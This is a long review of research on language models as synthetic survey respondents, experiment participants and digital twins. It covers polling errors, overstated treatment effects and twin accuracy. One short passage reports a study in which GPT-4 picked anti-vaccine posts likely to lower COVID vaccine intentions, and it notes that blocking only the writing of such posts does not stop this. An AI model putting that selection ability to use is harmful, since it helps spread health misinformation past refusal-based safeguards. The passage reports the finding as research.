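A simulation can match a population's overall opinion while being wrong about every group within it. For example, in a country that is half Democratic and half Republican, 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans might support a law. A model that estimates 10% and 90% would be 20 points off for each party but would still get the national figure of 50% right.

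Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 against the 2020 election study on abortion and unauthorized immigration. They found that accuracy at one level of grouping did not carry over to another, and that the models underrepresented minority opinions.

Verasight, an American survey company, has measured the errors of simulated samples in a series of reports. It sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic ones look bad. The first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared several models with a survey of 1,500 adults. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results. The average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points. Errors on disapproval of Donald Trump reached 15 points for some important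 groups, including Black respondents, and errors reached 30 points for the smallest groups.

Some of this error is noise in the human survey. If about 180 of the 1,500 respondents were Black, their figures have a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so a 15-point error probably comes from the model. For a group of 15 people the margin is 25 points, so a 30-point gap is only weak evidence of model error. The group results are therefore most convincing for large groups. In a later Verasight test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error was 6.6 points overall but 10.4 to 13.8 points within parties, which are large groups. Adding more simulated participants did not reduce the error.

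### Comparing models with a simple table

In the Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues, a conventional statistical model outperformed the language models, so a fair test needs to compare language models with a conventional one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using two large surveys. They took ten questions on subjects such as trust and gender roles from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and 16 questions asked in 63 countries from the World Values Survey. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, giving each model only a respondent's demographic facts and, for the American survey, party and political views.

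The simplest comparison was a lookup table that gave, for each combination of traits, the most common answer among a set-aside group of real respondents with those traits. Chen and colleagues also trained conventional statistical models on the same data. On the American questions, the best language models only tied the lookup table and did worse than the strongest statistical model. On the World Values Survey, every language model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the baseline at predicting individual answers. The models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well, so a study that reported only those distributions would have counted the result as a success.

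The lookup table has an advantage because it is built from real people's answers to the same question, which a pollster with a new question would not have. So the comparison doesn't show that a language model is useless for questions nobody has asked. Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusions to personas made from demographics.

The simulated answers exaggerated differences between groups, as Pew also found, but here the size of the exaggeration could be measured. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models made gaps between groups two to four times as wide as they were. A company using the models to choose which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The larger models exaggerated at least as much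 as the smallest.

### Elections

Researchers can compare simulated samples with election results instead of treating another poll as the truth. Most tests have used past elections, whose results may have been in the model's training data. For the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers could make forecasts before anyone knew the results.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. The researchers began with a table of 21 million combinations of voter characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas for each state from it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same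 day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The first row is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. These are errors in the margin between candidates, and the errors in each candidate's share are half as large.

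The simulated voters did worse on every line, but not by much. Most of the difference comes from their stronger lean toward Republicans. The typical error squared equals the average lean squared plus the remaining scatter squared, so the scatter is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulated voters, compared with 5.1 for the polls. A difference of 0.9 points across 14 races could easily be luck. However, not all of the simulation's accuracy comes from GPT-6 Sol, because the table of voters already reflected human data on how each state had voted in 2024 and how many Americans identified with each party in 2026.

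An academic team without Verasight's commercial interest got a larger error in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Amsterdam, simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections. They based their personas on research into how people understand a survey question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and choose a response. Each persona had a biography and memories of important events, and some also read news before answering. The researchers then estimated opinion in each type of voter and weighted the types by their numbers in the population.

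Richer personas favored Democrats more than personas with only demographics did. This shift was in the direction of the polls but went far past them, with simulated voters favoring Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas that read the news favored Democrats even more strongly than those that didn't, although this difference was very uncertain. Errors in the polls may account for part of the ten-point gap. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that human polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

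One simulation was too Republican and the other too Democratic in the same election year, so subtracting the same lean from both would not correct them. The simulations covered different races and used different methods, so a single method might still have a stable lean. A researcher would have to check that against real results over several elections before relying on it.

Compared with a large survey of voters, the simulated voters in the Verasight test understated group differences instead of exaggerating them. They got the direction of most differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. One likely reason they didn't exaggerate is that Americans already divide sharply by party when they vote, which leaves little room for exaggeration. Confidence in banks barely depends on party, so it leaves much more room.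 The method may matter too, because Verasight recorded probabilities instead of a single answer from each persona.

### Evidence from firms that sell synthetic polls

Companies are already using simulated respondents, although these questions remain unsettled. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that Aaru, a firm that simulates respondents, reached a valuation of $1 billion, and that the polling companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing synthetic panels. Another pollster, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people, so nearly a quarter of its respondents were simulated. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that the news site Axios presented Aaru's findings on trust in doctors as the views of Americans and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) has decided to exclude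 synthetic polls.

Companies that sell simulated samples report much better results than Verasight or Pew did. StatSocial says its digital twins, which it builds from data on people's real behavior, have an average error of 3.3 points, which would place their accuracy between that of random panels and volunteer panels. It also says they came within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote. Its benchmarks include published surveys from Pew, Gallup and the Census Bureau. A language model may have learned those results from its training text, so matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct forecast recorded before the results exist.

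The British firm Electric Twin compared its simulated audience with several human online samples that used the same recruitment targets and weighting. Its results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions, CMOtech UK reports. But on voting intention, the human samples differed by as much as 20 points. If one sample puts a party at 20% and another at 40%, any simulated figure between them falls within the range. The study is therefore better evidence that cheap online polls are unreliable than that the simulation is accurate. It is still relevant to buyers, many of whom would be choosing between a synthetic poll and a poor human one.

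### Why familiar questions come out better

The size of the error depends heavily on what the poll asks. Verasight's reports show the range.

| Questions | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Trump's approval and the House vote, several models (Morris) | 4 to 23, depending on the model |
| Trump's approval and the House vote, digital twins (Verasight) | about 2 |
| Newer questions, digital twins (Verasight) | up to 12.8 |
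| Coffee drinking and coffee brands (Morris and Leff) | 19.8 on average |

Pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades, and news sites publish the results every week. A model trained on that text can come close to the poll results by roughly reproducing the approval rates reported for groups such as Republicans, young people and college graduates. Approval, like voting, also depends strongly on party, which makes it easier to predict.

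Few people have published anything about how many cups of coffee Americans drink or which regional brands they buy, and political party does little to predict either. The model therefore has to rely on general impressions. *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, a coffee study, found that simulated consumers greatly overstated heavy coffee drinking and brand purchases, inflated the popularity of famous brands, and missed regional differences. Giving the model information about each person's related habits reduced some of these errors, but not enough to make the results reliable.

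Better models haven't clearly fixed the mismatch between simulated samples and polls. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, neither GPT-5's reasoning nor extra data about the respondents reliably helped, and the simulation failed on most new questions. Even on familiar questions, a simulation can match the poll well overall but miss an answer that some people give. In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people said they didn't know whether they approved of Trump or how they would vote, and the best model almost never gave that reply.

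Simulated samples match opinion polls most closely on questions that recent polls have already covered. For those questions, the existing polls would be almost as useful and cost less. Pollsters have the least reason to trust simulated samples on last night's news, untested products or small minorities.

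## Can simulated participants predict the results of experiments?

To simulate an experiment, a researcher shows each condition to a set of simulated participants and subtracts one condition's average answer from the other's. Errors that are the same in every condition cancel out, so a simulation that does badly on polls may still predict the results of experiments well.

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a letter from a family doctor makes people more willing to get a flu shot. A researcher sends each persona prompt to the model in separate runs, once with the letter and once without it. Both prompts end by asking how likely the person is to get a flu shot, from 0 to 100. If the answers average 63 with the letter and 58 without it, the estimated treatment effect is 5 points.

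Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far answers typically lie from the average. If the SD is 25 points, the letter's effect is 0.2 SD. By convention this is a small effect, and many real effects in survey experiments are no larger.

### Turing experiments

Aher and colleagues tried this approach on several classic studies. One concerned garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", which people often misread at first because "man" is the verb. Another followed Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The researchers counted the shocks each simulated participant gave. A model could have memorized these famous studies, so Aher and colleagues also wrote their own garden-path sentences and a new obedience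 scenario.

Their last experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that people's guesses about a quantity can scatter widely while the middle guess is close to the truth. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones, and if anything did worse, because some of them were too accurate. Nearly all of their simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to general-knowledge questions that most people can only guess at, such as the melting point of aluminum. An experiment testing whether a hint improves people's guesses would find no effect on such participants, because they would already know the answers.

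### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published a much larger test in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, meaning they had filed their plans in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with each experiment's messages and questions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

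The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 on the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts of the same results. According to Bickley's commentary on the paper, combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

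GPT-4 could have read about some of these studies during training, so the team looked separately at studies that weren't public by its training cutoff. The correlations remained high. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, compared with 0.85 for the whole archive. Memorized results therefore can't explain most of the accuracy.

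The correlations were lower on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, such as a dozen ways of encouraging people to exercise, against the same outcome. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the designers of a megastudy expect every treatment to work, so the differences between treatments are small and hard to predict. Across separate experiments, by contrast, a forecaster can predict much better just by knowing which opinions are easy to change.

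Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, but Bickley notes that it was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. In Pew's test of digital twins, Republicans were among the groups whose opinions the models estimated worst. A model may therefore be able to predict how a group responds to persuasion even if it simulates that group's opinions poorly.

The team also tested a harmful use: whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A safeguard that only blocks requests to write such posts would not prevent this use, because a model that refuses to write them may still be able to pick the most effective ones from a collection.

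The main flaw in the predictions was their size. GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

### How a perfect correlation can mislead

A high correlation means that larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones, even if the predicted sizes are wrong. Suppose the health agency tests five versions of its letter, with these invented results in standard deviations.

| Letter | Effect on people | Simulated effect |
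|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Each simulated effect is twice the real one plus 0.10, so the correlation is exactly 1. An agency that sends letter E has chosen the best one, but it will expect an effect of 0.40 and get 0.15. If it uses the simulated effect to set the sample size for a follow-up trial, it will recruit about a seventh of the people it needs, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect.

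Letter A is a false positive. It has no effect on people, but its simulated effect of 0.10 would be statistically significant, because with 5,000 simulated participants in each condition, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than 0.04. Predicting no effect for every letter would also give a lower average squared error than the simulation, at 0.007 compared with 0.030.

Shao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the real archive. GPT-4's average squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. Rescaling its predictions, with a correction estimated for each study from the other studies, brought the error to 66% below the same baseline. GPT-4's predictions were quite informative about which treatments work better, but a researcher needed human results to convert them into usable effect sizes.

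Researchers often call a simulation successful if its effect is close enough to the human one. In the same study, with a margin of 0.20 SD and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero passed on 72, because many of the human effects were small. A prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58 successes.

The better evidence for GPT-4 comes from the other 16, where a forecast of zero failed. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but ignored the treatment would produce only 1.6 such cases on average. GPT-4's predictions therefore responded to the treatments, though the overall pass rate does not show this.

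Newer models don't necessarily overestimate effects. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two published experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. For people's intentions, Sonnet was close enough to pass three of four planned comparisons, but a forecast of no effect would have passed all four. People's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 SD, while simulated participants' beliefs moved by 0.065 SD. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize this gap after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Sonnet recognized one of the experiments in all 20 checks, but its simulated participants still responded less strongly than people did.

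### Finding effects that people don't show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 as the participants. The experiments used written scenarios, mostly about psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, meaning the effects of one factor averaged over the others.

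That success rate overstates how well the simulations predict experiments, because many simulated effects were also significant where the human study had found no significant effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 published experiments found an effect. A program that always predicts an effect, and gets the direction right, will reproduce 90% of the published findings but be wrong about all 10 null results, which matter most to a researcher deciding whether an untested idea works.

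Simulations produce false positives partly because researchers can simulate as many participants as they like, so a small quirk in how the model reacts to wording becomes statistically significant. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which inflates standardized effects. A 5-point difference is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.5 if it is 10.

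The training text may add to the problem because journals are more likely to publish positive results. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test on biomedical papers, provides some evidence of this. When a model predicted the results of papers without analyzing their data, it predicted a significant effect for 63 of the 104 papers that had found none. The test had no simulated participants, but a model biased toward predicting positive results could have the same bias when it plays a participant.

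Famous experiments may be easier for a model to predict because textbooks describe them at length. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies and ran them on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They scored only findings that later human studies supported, such as the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when a choice is described as a gain and a gamble when it is described as a loss.

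The simulated and human results led to the same conclusion on an expected 36% to 59% of tests, depending on the model and the persona. They agreed much less on the size of the effects. The best score was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the sizes are identical and 0 means they match no better than two unrelated sets of numbers. Many of these models are small or cheap versions, so stronger ones may do better.

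Liu and colleagues also compared four kinds of persona, from none to a full backstory, and found that no kind was consistently best. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised its agreement with people from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual reasoning, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in games where players' choices affect one another.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers often want to simulate an experiment that nobody has run, so they have no human effect to compare with. They can still check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers, and hope that accurate effects will follow. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examined that assumption using an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change and measured belief,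 support for policies, and action, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and compared the models with two simple regressions trained on the human data.

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for each person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
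| Average error for treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models matched people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10).

Choosing the prompt that gives the most realistic answers can make predictions of treatment effects worse. When Li and Ji added examples of answers from similar real respondents, all three models gave their most realistic answers, but the error on treatment effects increased in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of action, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values, beliefs and norms reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher who had only untreated people's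 answers to compare against would probably not have chosen that prompt.

The errors were largest for action. Among real people, belief in climate change barely correlated with action (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers and reached 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The models seem to infer people's actions partly from their beliefs, which are a poor guide to behavior. Asking the models to weaken that link sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

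### Training models on past experiments

Researchers can also train a model on the results of earlier experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and two open models trained on it, called Socrates. The better model has 14 billion parameters, and its answers matched the distribution of human answers under various experimental conditions 13% more closely than GPT-4o's.

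This measures how realistic the answers are, and Li and Ji's results are a reason to check treatment effects separately. If a model is 3 points too high in one condition and 3 points too low in the other, its answers look realistic in both, but its estimate of the effect is off by 6 points.

The most disputed model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues released in 2025 after training it on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes their claim that it can predict and simulate human behavior "in any experiment expressible in language", and notes that critics soon challenged it. Part of the dispute is that a model that has seen many experiments of one type could predict the next answer from familiar patterns, without responding to the details of the new experiment as a person would.

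Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings from people and from several models, including Centaur. The ratings of people and models became significantly less similar, although the size of the drop varied by model.

Thirty scenarios on one subject can't show how Centaur does in experiments generally. But they are relevant to how researchers would use it, because the treatment in a survey experiment is often a change of a few words. A model that matches people's answers on familiar scenarios but misses how a change in wording affects those answers will get the treatment effect wrong. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to compare simulated and human answers for the particular experiment they have in mind.

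### Predicting what people do outside surveys

A field experiment measures behavior in an ordinary setting, such as whether customers pay their bills sooner after a reminder. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics research, and the predictions were right 78% of the time. Accuracy varied widely across experiments and was lowest on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these published experiments.

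Models can also underestimate real effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes an evaluation of GPT-4o mini on thousands of A/B tests by the news site Upworthy, which showed different headlines to different users and compared the results. The model predicted how often a typical user would click on each headline, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the real differences between headlines. Halving every simulated effect would correct for GPT-4's doubling of effects in the survey experiments, but it would have made these predictions even worse.

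A researcher can also ask the model to predict the result directly, without simulating participants. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released within months of each other, is very large, but it comes from a single experiment.

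The strongest evidence for direct forecasting comes from testing current models on results they could not have seen. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the advance plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized experiments, and had them forecast the size of each effect without internet access. She compared the forecasts with the results in papers released after each model's training cutoff. The table gives the average squared error, in squared standard deviations, for 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onward.

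| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Zero every time | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero, and half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. In the survey archive, GPT-4's unscaled predictions were only 10% better than predicting zero. Part of this gap may come from differences between the experiments in the two studies.

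The newer models' forecasts were also much closer to the right size. For each additional 1 SD in Astra's forecast, the reported effect rose by about 0.86 SD, so Astra overstated the differences between treatments only slightly.

Vivalt's models forecast a study's average effect from its plan, without playing any participants, so her results don't show that simulated participants would do as well. The accuracy of those forecasts is still a baseline that simulation should beat, because a researcher who only wants the average effect has little reason to generate thousands of simulated answers if one well-informed forecast is just as accurate.

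The sample is also selective. Vivalt's procedure extracted 14,103 questions from the study plans, but her main analysis uses only 1,459 of them, mostly because the others had no matching result in the papers. Language models wrote and reviewed the questions.

Much of the average squared error in the predictions comes from a few papers. Vivalt also had the models give a range for each effect, and the ranges tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. A researcher could use that width to decide which experiments most need human participants, though a model can also give a narrow range that misses the true effect.

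## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

A poll or an experiment needs only averages, so a simulation can be wrong about every participant and still give a useful result. Some uses are harder because they require predictions about particular people. A company might want to know which of its customers would accept a price rise, or a researcher who has lost touch with half of a panel might want to fill in the missing answers. These uses require a digital twin. A researcher builds one by collecting a great deal of information about one person and putting it in the prompt, then asks the model questions that the information doesn't answer.

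### Interviews and questionnaires

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults, built from interviews of about two hours each. A voice program conducted the interviews, using questions from an existing study of American lives. It first asked for the person's life story, then moved on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. It also made up follow-up questions, about 82 per interview. If a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it could ask about favorite trails. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words.

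The same people then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues made each twin by putting the person's interview transcript in a prompt and instructing the model to imitate that person. The first version of the study used GPT-4o. The latest revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds twins built from survey answers.

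*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires. More than 2,000 Americans answered about 500 questions over four sessions, taking 145 minutes in total on average. More than half of the questions concerned personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, classic psychology experiments and prices. The prompt for each person's twin contains all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters in all. The dataset is public, so anyone can build the twins.

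### What an 85% score means

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, because they misread it, change their minds, or never had a firm opinion. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions again and counting how often the answers agree, which is called test-retest accuracy. Park and colleagues' participants matched their own earlier answers on 79.5% of the General Social Survey questions.

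The best-known result from the first version of the study is that the interview-based twins were 85% accurate. That number is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest accuracy. If someone repeats 80% of their answers when retested and their twin matches 68% of the person's answers, the score is 68 / 80 = 85%, even though the twin got about a third of the answers wrong.

The table gives the latest figures for 150 questions from the survey. The right-hand column divides each figure by 79.5%.

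| Source of the answers | Answers matched | As a share of test-retest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

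The 85% ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that knows nothing about the person and always gives the most common answer would score 75%. The 20-point gap in raw accuracy between the most common answer and the person's own repeat is more informative. Interviews closed half of that gap, and interviews combined with surveys closed two-thirds. Those are substantial gains, and the combined twins did as well as a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions (72.6%).

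A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so test-retest accuracy isn't strictly a ceiling, although researchers often use it as one. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, more or less at random. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that always answers yes will match them 80% of the time.

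### Nineteen new studies

Most of the questions in these early tests came from well-known surveys and experiments, which the models had probably read about. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, using 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, fake news and hiring algorithms. The participants were 1,784 of the people whose answers make up Twin-2K-500. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions with each person's earlier answers in its prompt. The team compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

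Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by distance, which is more forgiving than counting exact matches:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

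| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers made it only 0.002 more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain. It was 0.014 more accurate than with a prompt that contained nothing about the person. In the original Twin-2K-500 test, the simulated twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's own consistency, so people reproduced their own answers about 82% of the time. That test used different questions, but if the 82% figure is roughly right here too, the personal information closed only about a sixth of the gap in accuracy between the prompt without personal information and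 people repeating their own answers.

Changing the setup didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and the psychology model Centaur, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. They preregistered the 164 outcomes and the use of correlation, but added the accuracy measure and the comparisons between prompts in exploratory analysis.

The correlations are far below those in the first version of the interview study, but the two teams calculated different things. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team measured the correlation across questions for each person. That can be high even if a twin is built with no information about the person, because some answers are common and others rare for almost everyone. A correlation across people is closer to what a researcher needs to find out who is likely to vote or buy something.

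### Why accuracy and correlation part ways

On one of the 164 outcomes, a rating of how little control people felt they had, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. An invented example with four people shows how this can happen.

| | Own rating (1 to 7) | Persona from demographics | Twin from all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
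| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average gap | | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with own ratings | | 0 | 1 |

Both simulations are off by one point on average, so both have an accuracy of 0.833. But the twins put the four people in the right order, while the personas' order is useless. The twins are therefore the better choice for finding the two people who feel least in control, though both simulations are off by a point on how in control Carla feels.

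With squared errors, the relationship can be written out. Let people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the twins' answers a standard deviation of s. If the two averages differ by b and the correlation is r, then

average squared error = b² + 1 + s² − 2rs.

In the mega-study, b was typically 0.352. With that b and an invented s of 0.6, raising the correlation r from 0.145 to 0.197 lowers the error from 1.31 to 1.25, less than 5%. At correlations this low, most of the error comes from the other terms.

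The formula also implies that variation among the twins reduces the error only if r is greater than s/2. With a correlation of 0.2, twins whose answers varied as much as people's do would be less accurate than twins who all gave the same answer. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Making them vary more would give a more realistic picture of the population, but would make the twins worse at matching individuals unless the correlation also rose.

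### A panel worth about ten people

The same gap of 0.352 standard deviations can be used to judge how well a whole panel of twins estimates an average. Squared, it gives an error of about 0.12. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten people. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the twins' average as roughly equivalent to the average of ten people (strictly, 0.12 corresponds to about eight). Adding more twins wouldn't improve the estimate, because they share the same error.

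The interview study allows the same calculation for a newer model and more familiar questions. Simulations based on demographics missed the human average by 0.31 standard deviations, which also corresponds to a sample of about ten people. Twins built from interviews and surveys missed it by 0.16, which corresponds to about 39. Both sample sizes are overestimates, because squaring the average gap gives too little weight to the few questions with very large gaps.

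*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a preprint by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), also examined whether the twins were limited by the model or by the information about each person. The researchers trained a conventional machine learning model on some participants' earlier answers and their answers to each new question, then used it to predict everyone else's answers to that question. The conventional model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed no answers to the new question, so using them would spare researchers from collecting that data. But even with 650 people to learn from, the conventional model's correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the earlier answers contained little information about how people would respond to the new questions, in which case a better language model would gain little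 from them. A conventional model trained on many more people might find more.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from the people they were modeled on. Besides varying too little, the twins relied on demographics. Their answers were closer to those of the persona with 14 facts (an average gap of 0.132 of the scale) than to the real person's (0.252). Some of that closeness is to be expected, because the same model wrote the twins' and the persona's answers, and people's own answers contain noise.

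The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A company that used twins to choose between products would get more reliable answers about its richer customers. Correlations were higher on reasoning, personality and people's dealings with technology, and lower on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than another.

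The twins' answers also expressed opinions that the people they modeled didn't share. They showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less concern about algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. Yet the twins rated ideas as less creative when the ideas were labeled as coming from humans.

The twins were also too rational and knew too much. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get everything right. They failed to show some well-known human biases, such as the tendency to choose a middle option because it is in the middle. They showed a strong default effect, in which people stick with the preselected option, in a famous published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The likely explanation is that the published experiment leaked into the training data, so a researcher who checked the twins only against the famous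 version would have trusted them too much.

### The case for interviews

Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their own twins and found that interviews and surveys removed some of the distortions. A simulation given only demographics matched a simulation with no personal information on 75% of questions, and matched the real person on 61%. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the simulation with no personal information on 64% of questions and the real person on 73%. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6, but the gap by religious attendance grew.

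In the economic games, where choices had a cost, the twins' predictions were no better than assuming everyone made the sample's average choice, and the extra information didn't help. The twins still played too much like people maximizing their earnings. In the five experiments, twins built from interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations based on demographics.

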